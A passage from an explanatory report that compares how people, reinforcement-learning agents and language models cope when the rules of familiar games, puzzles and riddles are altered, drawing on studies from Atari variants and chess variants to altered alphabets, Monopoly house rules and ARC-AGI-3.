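| Freeway | Cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
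| Pong | Opponent stands still after a return | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Player can shoot only when necessary | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields shifted three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

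People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, slightly in Bank Heist and more in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost over half its performance in ten. The loss in Bowling, one of those ten, is doubtful because IMPALA scored below random play in both versions, and its raw score rose, though random play improved more.

### Who played better afterwards?

Blüml and colleagues point out that their measure shows only how much each player's performance changed, not who was better. In the raw scores, DQN beat the average person on 14 of the 15 games before the changes but on only two afterwards, Space Invaders and StarGunner. IMPALA led on 12 games before the changes and five afterwards. PPO, M-DQN and i-DQN each led on at least 12 games before and no more than four afterwards. C51 was available for only some of the games.

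In these cases, the agents went from playing better than people to playing worse. This hardly ever happens in the evidence from chess and Go, because the programs start so far ahead. In the Atari games, many agents fell to the level of random play or below it, so even a large lead over people would have been lost.

Four of IMPALA's seven reversals are uncertain because so few people played each game. The 95% confidence intervals for people and IMPALA overlap in Amidar, Boxing, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. People finished clearly ahead in the other three games, Bank Heist, Kangaroo and River Raid.

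The relative change can be misleading. In Pong, people improved by 55% and IMPALA got 10% worse, but IMPALA still beat the lazy opponent by six points, while people lost to it by 12.

### Is the comparison fair?

The choice of variations favoured people, because Blüml and colleagues selected ones on which most agents had scored lower and people seemed likely to score as well or better. This is a reasonable way to show that agents learn shortcuts, since a few clear cases are enough, but it exaggerates how often agents fail on easy changes. The researchers had tested the agents on 32 variations and used 15 of these with people. IMPALA lost over half its raw score on nine of those 15, but on only six of the other 17.

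Small details of a variation can also change the result. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, PPO made about eight crossings and M-DQN almost none. In another version, called "stop all cars edge", PPO made 39 crossings and M-DQN made 40, more than in the ordinary game. IMPALA did better in the first version, with 35 crossings, than in the second, with 11. If the researchers had tested people on the second version, PPO and M-DQN would have looked adaptable and IMPALA brittle.

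People also had more information than the agents. The study's example instruction page, for the game Freeway, gives the aim, the scoring and the controls, and includes the sentence "All cars are stopped." If every participant saw a page like this, only the agents faced the changes without warning. The agents were also never told the aim and had to infer it from the score.

People could also keep learning during the test, unlike the agents. Because people always played the original game first, some of their improvement may have happened even without a change to the game. Fatigue would have lowered their scores instead. In Ms. Pac-Man, most people's scores had already fallen between the practice session and the first test, so the new maze may not be the only cause of their later drop. Having half the participants play the variation first would have helped to separate these effects.

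Many of the human gains are also statistically weak. In seven of the 13 games where scores rose, the confidence intervals for scores before and after the change overlap. This does not rule out a real improvement, because the same people played both versions, but it makes the size of the gain uncertain. In Asterix, even random play scored nine times as much after the change. Subtracting the random score does not correct for that if every successful action now earns more points.

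The participants were novices, and on all 15 original games they scored lower than the professional game testers in earlier research. In River Raid, for example, the novices scored 2,407 and the testers 17,118. Testers had more skill to lose, but they might also have recognised at once which habits still worked, as the similarity account would suggest.

The study also did not train agents from scratch on the changed games for comparison, as Farebrother and colleagues did. This matters most for the colour changes, because Blüml and colleagues gave PPO small greyscale pictures, as is common in Atari research. Painting a boxer red might be trivial for a person but make the boxer hard for the agent to tell from the background. If an agent trained on the red version also did badly, the cause would be the limited visual input rather than a shortcut.

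None of these problems fully explains the agents' failures, because agents with hundreds of hours of practice should not need a description to cross a road where nothing moves.

### IMPALA and the professional testers

Across the wider set of variations, IMPALA's average score stayed above the professional testers' average. This average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it can be high even though IMPALA scored zero in several games.

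The testers never played the variations, however. The novices' average in River Raid rose more than fivefold after the change, and the testers' might have risen too. IMPALA's result shows that an agent can lose much of its skill and still score more than a strong human does in the ordinary game, but not that it would beat that person in the changed game.

### When people lose their advantage

People know a lot about the world before they play a game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by making it harder to use. They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the aim.

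| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need a new sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
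| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people explored almost at random. So many quit that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many who finished said they had managed only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

The full game was too hard for learning agents, so Dubey and colleagues gave an agent redrawn versions of a simpler game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the character did not significantly affect the agent's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen and so depends on visual similarity.

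Redrawing the pictures slowed people far more than the agent in relative terms, but people were still much faster. In the simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the redrawn ones, while the agent needed about four million with either.

Dubey and colleagues had the agent learn each version from the beginning, so it had no skill to lose. Their experiment tested the effect of removing the head start that people bring from everyday life, so it does not contradict the results from Atari games. An agent trained on the normal pictures and then frozen would face a harder test, and DQN's collapse in Boxing after a colour change suggests that it might fail badly.

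Prior knowledge can also lead people to stop too early. Another small game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 participants assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. As in the chess problems with a familiar checkmate, people found an answer that seemed good enough and didn't look for a better one.

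### Newer results from 2026

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that the Atari results do not depend on one version of the software. The team rebuilt the games from scratch and trained PPO agents on 15 of them. The agents again scored lower on most variations, including simplifications. In several games, agents that learned from the screen failed when only the graphics changed. The team tested no people. They also warn that some modifications change the aim, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the results hard to compare. For example, some variations punish shooting, and an agent that keeps shooting in them has not necessarily misunderstood the original game.

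Describing the game differently to an agent can remove much of this weakness. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of objects instead of a picture. An agent lost 30% of its score on the HackAtari variations when the list gave each object's position on the screen, but the same kind of network lost only 4% when the positions were relative to the player's character. The second agent also scored about twice as high in the ordinary games, at roughly human level.

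An agent given screen positions has to learn what to do about an object just to its right separately for each part of the screen, while an agent given relative positions learns this once. But the researchers took the object positions from the game's memory and chose which object to measure from, so they had already solved part of the problem that an agent working from the screen image has to solve.

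### Which changes favour whom?

When a game's appearance changes, people lose less skill than agents that learn from the screen, as long as people can still tell what things are. When Blüml and colleagues changed the colours in River Raid, IMPALA's score fell from 17,421 to 721. The score of an agent that received only the outlines of objects barely changed, from 7,958 to 7,850. For changes of this kind, the form of an agent's input matters more than whether the player is human.

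Removing something that an agent exploited gives an advantage to players who know the game's real aim. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents had learned to pursue the monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, IMPALA scored nothing, while people could still climb to the joey.

New layouts seem to hurt both people and trained agents. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, performance fell by about 37% for people and 87% for IMPALA, by the researchers' measure. IMPALA scored almost four times as much as people in the original maze, but nearly the same in the new one. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have learned safe routes that no longer existed, much as chess players lose the use of their memorised openings.

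An agent can keep its lead over people after some changes. IMPALA kept about 70% of its performance when the shields in Space Invaders moved, and lost none when the mountains disappeared from StarGunner.

Redrawing a game's objects to hide or falsify their meaning hurts people most. Such changes favour an agent only if it can keep learning, and even then it may need hundreds of times as many actions as a person. For a frozen agent, which can no longer learn, the redrawing is a change of appearance, and agents that learn from the screen have done worst on changes of that kind.

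## How well do language models reason when familiar rules are altered?

The best language models of 2026 can follow a stated new rule almost perfectly in simple letter puzzles. Models from 2023 often failed at these puzzles, and people still make many mistakes on them. Models are less reliable when someone changes a familiar riddle without saying so, at least if they answer without working through it first.

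### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test compares a model's score on an ordinary task with its score after one rule has changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In each, the two versions require the same reasoning steps but have different right answers. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both versions if they are equally hard. A model that has learned answers or habits that fit only the usual rule should score lower on the altered version.

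A low score could also mean that the model misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added comprehension checks, which are easier questions about the rule itself. One of their tasks was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. To check that a model understood this, they asked it which number follows a given one, such as 18, which is followed by 20 in base 9.

In the chess task, a model had to judge whether four opening moves, two by each side, were legal. The altered version swaps the starting squares of the knights and bishops, which is one of the 960 arrangements in Chess960. The opening 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, where B stands for bishop, is legal in ordinary chess. Each side advances the pawn in front of its king, which frees the bishop beside the king, and then moves that bishop. After the swap, a knight stands beside the king, and the bishops stand next to the rooks,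 blocked by their own pawns. No white bishop can reach e2, so the opening is illegal. The opening 1. e4 e6 2. Ne3 Ng6, where N stands for knight, is illegal in ordinary chess but legal after the swap, because only a knight that starts beside the king can reach those squares in one move.

OpenAI's GPT-4, reasoning step by step, judged whether 400 chess openings were legal, both in ordinary chess and with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped. Half of the openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap. GPT-4 judged 87.8% correctly in ordinary chess and 53.6% after the swap. Guessing would score 50%, and with 400 openings a difference that small could be luck. If GPT-4 had kept judging by the ordinary rules, it would have scored about 12%, because every correct answer flips after the swap. It named the new starting squares correctly every time, so it seems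 that it could state the new rule but not apply it reliably.

The table shows GPT-4's results on six of the tasks, again with step-by-step reasoning. In the card game SET, players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of four features, including the number of symbols. GPT-4 was given two of the cards and had to find the third.

| Task | Change | Score with the usual rule | Score after the change |
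|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set of cards in SET | Exactly two cards must share a number | 100% | 61% |
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predict what a program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
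| Name a note in a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64.3% | 44.9% |

Most of GPT-4's scores after the change are well above chance, so it had some general skill at these tasks. Familiarity also mattered, since GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74%) and base 8 (60%), which programmers use, than in base 9, even though 9 is closer to 10. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88%, and its score in base 8 matched its score in base 10.

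Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they hypothesize that people might also do worse under a new rule when time is short, and could manage it with enough time to think and revise. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder than the originals. For example, musicians often recall a tune in its usual key and then shift each note, which adds a step.

### Altered alphabets

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and models on the same altered letter-string analogies. In an unaltered problem, abcd changes to abce, and the task is to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The researchers altered the alphabet and showed it with each problem. In one version, e and m trade places, so m follows d and e follows l. If abcd now changes to abcm,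 ijkl should change to ijke. Other versions moved up to 20 letters or used symbols instead of letters.

On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, 263 people recruited online answered 75% correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply, most of all when symbols replaced the letters. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder problems, which added a twist such as reversing the order of the letters. On problems with one twist, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%, and people also did much worse with symbols than with letters.

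In a second experiment, Lewis and Mitchell used grids of digits that follow a pattern, with one entry missing, normally the one at the bottom right.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Missing entry elsewhere | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

Moving the gap took GPT-4 from about ten points ahead of people to almost 30 behind, even though it could still identify the gap's location in all nine positions when the researchers asked. Replacing the digits with symbols made hardly any difference to GPT-4 or people, though it looks like a more drastic change.

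### Was counting the problem?

The altered alphabets were part of a longer dispute over how well language models reason by analogy. In 2023 psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students at several kinds of analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, then tested GPT-3 and people with a fully scrambled alphabet, and GPT-3 did worse than with the normal one.

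In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after another, a solver has to work out positions, and language models of that time were bad at counting. People did better than GPT-4 on these problems, but when the researchers let GPT-4 write and run small programs, it did about as well as people. It used the programs only to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. It found the pattern itself and usually explained it correctly.

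This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the pattern, but it does not show that counting was its only problem. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4 to give only an answer. The version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which might have improved its score even without the programs. Counting is also a poor explanation for the grids of digits, where GPT-4 failed after a change that left the pattern and the symbols unchanged.

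How often a model fails may matter more to its users than whether it miscounted or misunderstood the rules. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting how later models would do, because a developer can fix poor counting more easily than an inability to reason about new rules.

### The same puzzles in 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled-alphabet problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four from Chinese developers. The pattern moves through the alphabet one place at a time in the easier set and two at a time in the harder set.

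| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on the harder set, so four of the five models did better and one did worse. Long and colleagues did not test the models with the normal alphabet, so their results don't show how much accuracy each model lost when it was scrambled. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which scored so close to 100% that the scrambling can have lowered its accuracy by at most about one percentage point on the easier set and three on the harder one.

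The gap that began the dispute has therefore closed for the best model in the comparison, but not for every recent model. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B scored only 7% and 3% on repairing faulty sequences in the harder set. The high scores call for caution for two reasons. All the problems use the same scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. The human figure is also modest because it comes from paid volunteers who had at most ten minutes for the experiment. People with more time might do much better.

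Training a model to reason does not by itself remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning were less accurate when the questions included rules contrary to fact, falling from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. Their written reasoning showed that they fell back on what they had memorised.

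Nobody seems to have repeated the swapped-piece chess test on a 2026 reasoning model. Ordinary chess was still difficult for language models in 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rates OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at low effort, at only 758, so the model had little chess skill to lose in a variant. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares positions closer to a model's likely training data with positions further from it, but includes no human players.

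### Riddles without the trick

In the tests described so far, researchers stated the new rule or showed the new alphabet in the prompt. They can also change one detail of a famous riddle without mentioning the change. The solver then has all the information but has to notice that the usual answer no longer fits.

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that the horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, and to 100 people at Princeton University.

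| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles easier, as one would expect, but all nine models did worse on them. About 91% of the models' wrong answers on these riddles relied on a clever interpretation that the question did not need. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the change best and usually switched to the plain answer.

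Memorisation seems to explain much of the models' difficulty. Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. When a model could complete a riddle almost word for word, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. Luchins's participants made a similar mistake with the water jugs.

The comparison between models and people is uneven. The researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, which removed only eight of 600, so most participants apparently had no memorized answer to mislead them. The models, by contrast, were experts on these riddles. A closer human match would be people who know the originals by heart, and some of them might also give the original answer, such as that Friday is a horse, to an altered riddle.

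The models also answered with their reasoning mode switched off, so they did not work through the problem at length before replying. The results may therefore understate what the same models can do with more time.

Other collections of altered puzzles show the same kind of error. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and describes models repeating the standard solution when it no longer fits. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek and colleagues (2025) edited famous puzzles until they were trivial. They kept the ones on which large models still gave the old answer, so the failure rate in their collection exaggerates how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. The choice of Atari variations skewed the agents' results in the same way.

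### Humanity's First Exam

A newer test measures how often the best models make mistakes on easy questions, but not how they adapt to new rules. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required models to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, for 16 correct answers in total, the average fell to 86%.

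To calculate the stricter score, they asked each question six times. If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is:

chance = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance is 1 for six correct answers, 5/15 (one third) for five, and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries at a family is right 96% of the time on a single try but scores only 33% on this stricter measure.

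The fall from about 97% to 86% therefore measures consistency. The variants change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the logic of the task, so a model has no new rule to learn. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions for the test, so these were not familiar versions either. If the variants had required adaptation, models should have done clearly worse on them, but among the 12 best models, the rate of four correct answers in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants.

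People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, with one attempt each. That is below the best models' 96% to 98%, although the researchers had chosen questions that people found easy and that some earlier model had failed. The human 90.8% is not comparable with the models' 86%, which required 16 correct answers in a row. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each try would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. This is a rough guide to how severe the stricter score is, because real mistakes are not independent.

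Only 8% of the wrong answers bear on altered rules. In those, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning also helped greatly with symbols and arithmetic. On such tasks, the stricter score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort. The models in the riddle experiment might likewise have noticed more of the altered details with their reasoning mode on.

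## How quickly do people and systems recover under new rules?

People used to learn unfamiliar games in far fewer attempts than trained systems. By December 2026, the best language models had caught up on the main test of this ability, a set of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 whose rules players have to discover. However, players have no old habits to unlearn in those games. No study seems to have followed experts and programs through the same change to a familiar game, from the first attempt until they stopped improving.

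### First loss and remaining loss

Suppose an expert scores 100 points in a familiar game, 70 right after a rule changes, and 95 after 20 games of practice. A program might fall only to 90 but stay there because its developers have switched off learning. The program loses less at first, but the expert scores higher after 20 games.

Many experiments measure only the initial loss of skill. Blüml and colleagues, for example, did not let their Atari agents keep learning, so the agents could not have recovered however long they played. The StarCraft 2 study followed players for many games after the rules changed, but it measured their speed, not their decisions.

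Some of the remaining loss may occur only because the new game is harder. A program that has learned the variant from scratch gives a rough idea of how well the variant can be played.

### A new AlphaZero for each set of rules

The new copies of AlphaZero that Tomašev and colleagues trained for their nine chess variants are programs of this kind. They all used the same settings and learned only from games against themselves.

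Training took one million steps of 4,096 positions each, and the network learned from about one in eight of the positions it generated. This implies that it generated about 34 billion positions per variant, or over 200 million games if games averaged 150 half-moves. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

These figures measure how much AlphaZero practiced, which may be more than it needed. It might have played well long before training ended, and a network that started with AlphaZero's knowledge of ordinary chess might have needed less practice. The researchers describe the training as decades of human play within a day.

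Nobody was an expert in most of these variants, so the researchers had no opponents of known strength to rate the new programs against. They relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik. For each variant, he assessed 1,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at a minute per move, and 200 more that began from common openings. He found that counting stalemate as a win made little difference to the opening and middlegame. Letting pawns move sideways made the game "incredibly complex", because a player can always repair a weak pawn formation. Kramnik judged the games and their appeal, so his comments do not show how well he would have played them.

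Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match of no-castling chess, one of the variants, in December 2019. At a no-castling tournament in Chennai the following month, 89% of games had a winner. Players could evidently take up the new game without millions of practice games. The low number of draws might mean that they made more mistakes than usual, but AlphaZero also drew less often without castling.

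### What would a chess player have to relearn?

Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how well opening knowledge from ordinary chess would serve a player in each variant. Before any search, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability, p. The researchers converted these probabilities into an effective number of candidate moves, m:

m = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Three equally likely moves give m = 3, while one almost certain move gives a value close to 1. To compare the ordinary chess network with a variant's network, the researchers took the larger of the two probabilities for each move, rescaled them to add up to 1 and calculated m again. The increase over the chess network's own m is the number of extra moves a chess player would need to consider. For example, if the chess network is split evenly between moves A and B, and the variant's network between B and C, m rises from 2 to 3, so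 the player has one extra move to consider.

In one variant, pawns can never advance two squares. The network for this variant puts 60% of its weight on four first moves that get only 13% from the chess network, so a chess player would start by looking at the wrong moves. In Torpedo chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere, the Torpedo and chess networks give the most weight to the same first move. Comparing the networks' first moves gives some idea of how much skill a player would lose initially, but it does not show how many games the player would lose by overlooking Torpedo's extra pawn moves.

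Piece values learned under the old rules can also mislead. The researchers estimated the values for each variant from 10,000 fast games by fitting a formula that predicts the result from the pieces each side has left. The table gives these estimates in pawns.

| Game | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
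| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

An expert who still counted a knight as three pawns would turn down good exchanges in the sideways variant. But a person can read this table of piece values and correct the mistake before the first game, which is why Tomašev and colleagues offer it as a guide for human players. AlphaZero had no comparable way to use such guidance and learned the values by playing.

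### House rules in Monopoly

When nobody announces a change, a player has to notice it, work out what it is and adjust. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, use Monopoly as their example because many families play it with house rules. They expect people who know the original game to adapt with little trouble, while even a small change can ruin the play of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

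The researchers' own agent keeps an explicit record of the game's fixed facts, such as the price of a property, and its rules, such as which square a player reaches by rolling a five from Baltic Avenue. The agent detects a change when an observation contradicts this record. It then searches for a small edit to the rules that would explain the observation, and practises with the edited rules in simulated games while the real one continues. This practice takes computing time but reduces the number of real games the agent needs.

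Some changes take longer to notice than others. A player can spot a new price the first time someone pays it. A loaded die is harder to detect because any single roll could have come from a fair die. If a die showed six on a third of its rolls instead of a sixth, the expected excess of sixes would reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion, after about 20 rolls.

### Results from DARPA's novelty programme

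The US defence research agency DARPA tested Monopoly programs in the SAIL-ON programme, which aimed to produce agents that could handle unexpected changes. In each trial, a program played 100 games against three simple scripted opponents. The evaluators introduced a change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the competing teams which changes to expect.

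*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) describes the program that did best on most measures. It looks only one step ahead and values the resulting position with a handwritten formula. The formula contains the current rents, prices and dice probabilities, so the program can use a new rent as soon as it registers the change. The researchers chose this design because they could not train a large network for changes they did not know about.

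Before any change, the program won 76% of its games and the next best team's program won 64%. Four equal players would each win 25%. Each cell in the table shows the results after easy, medium and hard changes, in that order.

| Kind of change | Trials in which the program noticed | Program's win rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% | 58%, 62%, 43% |
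| New amounts, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% | 62%, 69%, 46% |
| New board layout or colour groups | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% | 58%, 51%, 68% |

The program detected only about a third of the harder layout changes, yet it kept winning about 80% of its games. The simulator reports many current values directly, so the program probably used the new layout without detecting the change. It is harder for a person at a real board to use a new rule without noticing it.

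The ranking reversed after hard changes that introduced new types of property or action. The program's win rate fell to 29%, barely above the 25% expected with four equal players, while a rival that had been weaker before the change won 43%. The program's formula was written for rents and prices, so it could not account for an unfamiliar kind of action.

These win rates don't show how fast the program recovered, because they combine the first games after the change with later ones. They also depend on the opponents, so the rise from 76% to 94% after one set of changes may mean that the scripted players coped badly. All the opponents were programs, so the results provide no human baseline and don't test the expectation that people handle house rules easily.

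### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, each with several levels. People and programs both start without being told the controls, the rules or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions do not help. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

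These games were designed to be unlike any existing game, and they use no letters, numbers or recognisable objects. The test therefore measures how fast someone learns rules from scratch, with no initial loss of skill to recover from.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Across all candidate games, successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

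### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions a program took, a, with a human reference, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human reference for a level is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A program that beats the reference gets a little extra credit, which can make up for a slower level. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game with five levels, a program that finishes only the first three, at human speed, scores 40%.

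To limit costs, the foundation stops a program once it has used five times as many actions as humans use on a level. A program that would have needed six times the human number gets a zero, the same score as one that would never have learned. A very low score therefore doesn't show whether a program was learning slowly or not at all.

The human reference comes only from people who completed the level. If four or five people completed it, the reference is the number of actions taken by the third most efficient. A forum user, momom2, objects that this guarantees people a high score and ignores how the average participant did. The objection is fair, because the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people in ten solved each one, and a typical person would score well below 100%. But excluding people who failed makes the reference harder to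 beat, which exaggerates the gap between people and programs when programs score low and makes the programs' success more convincing when they score high.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

The scores below come from two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, so this is the setup closest to a plain model. The other uses a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long. The March and September scores come from the foundation and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

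| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. In the standard setup, a model can keep notes but loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. Human participants did not have this limitation, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison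 with people, while the standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies.

Other developers wrote software specifically for games of this kind. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Two Claude models scored 99% this way, but this was on the 25 public games, which are easier and available to anyone designing such software. A program from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another game.

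The annual ARC Prize competition uses hidden games and allows much less computing power. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open-source language model on a single graphics card. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Its weights do not change in response to the test games. To learn a new game, it only has to update these files, whereas AlphaZero had to rebuild its network.

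### Has people's advantage lasted?

People's advantage over older trained systems was more consistent in how few attempts they needed to recover than in how much skill they lost at first. They initially lost less in many of the altered Atari games, but in Chess960 the best estimates suggest that experts lose more than engines that search. Programs that had to learn through trial and error needed far more practice than people. In Dubey and colleagues' redrawn video game, for instance, people needed thousands of actions and the agent needed millions.

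This advantage has disappeared on ARC-AGI-3. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it summarised each unfamiliar game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. It learned from a few observations, as people do, rather than by trying moves at random.

The test counts only actions, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human participants $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. People therefore cost less per game than Astra, although they needed more actions.

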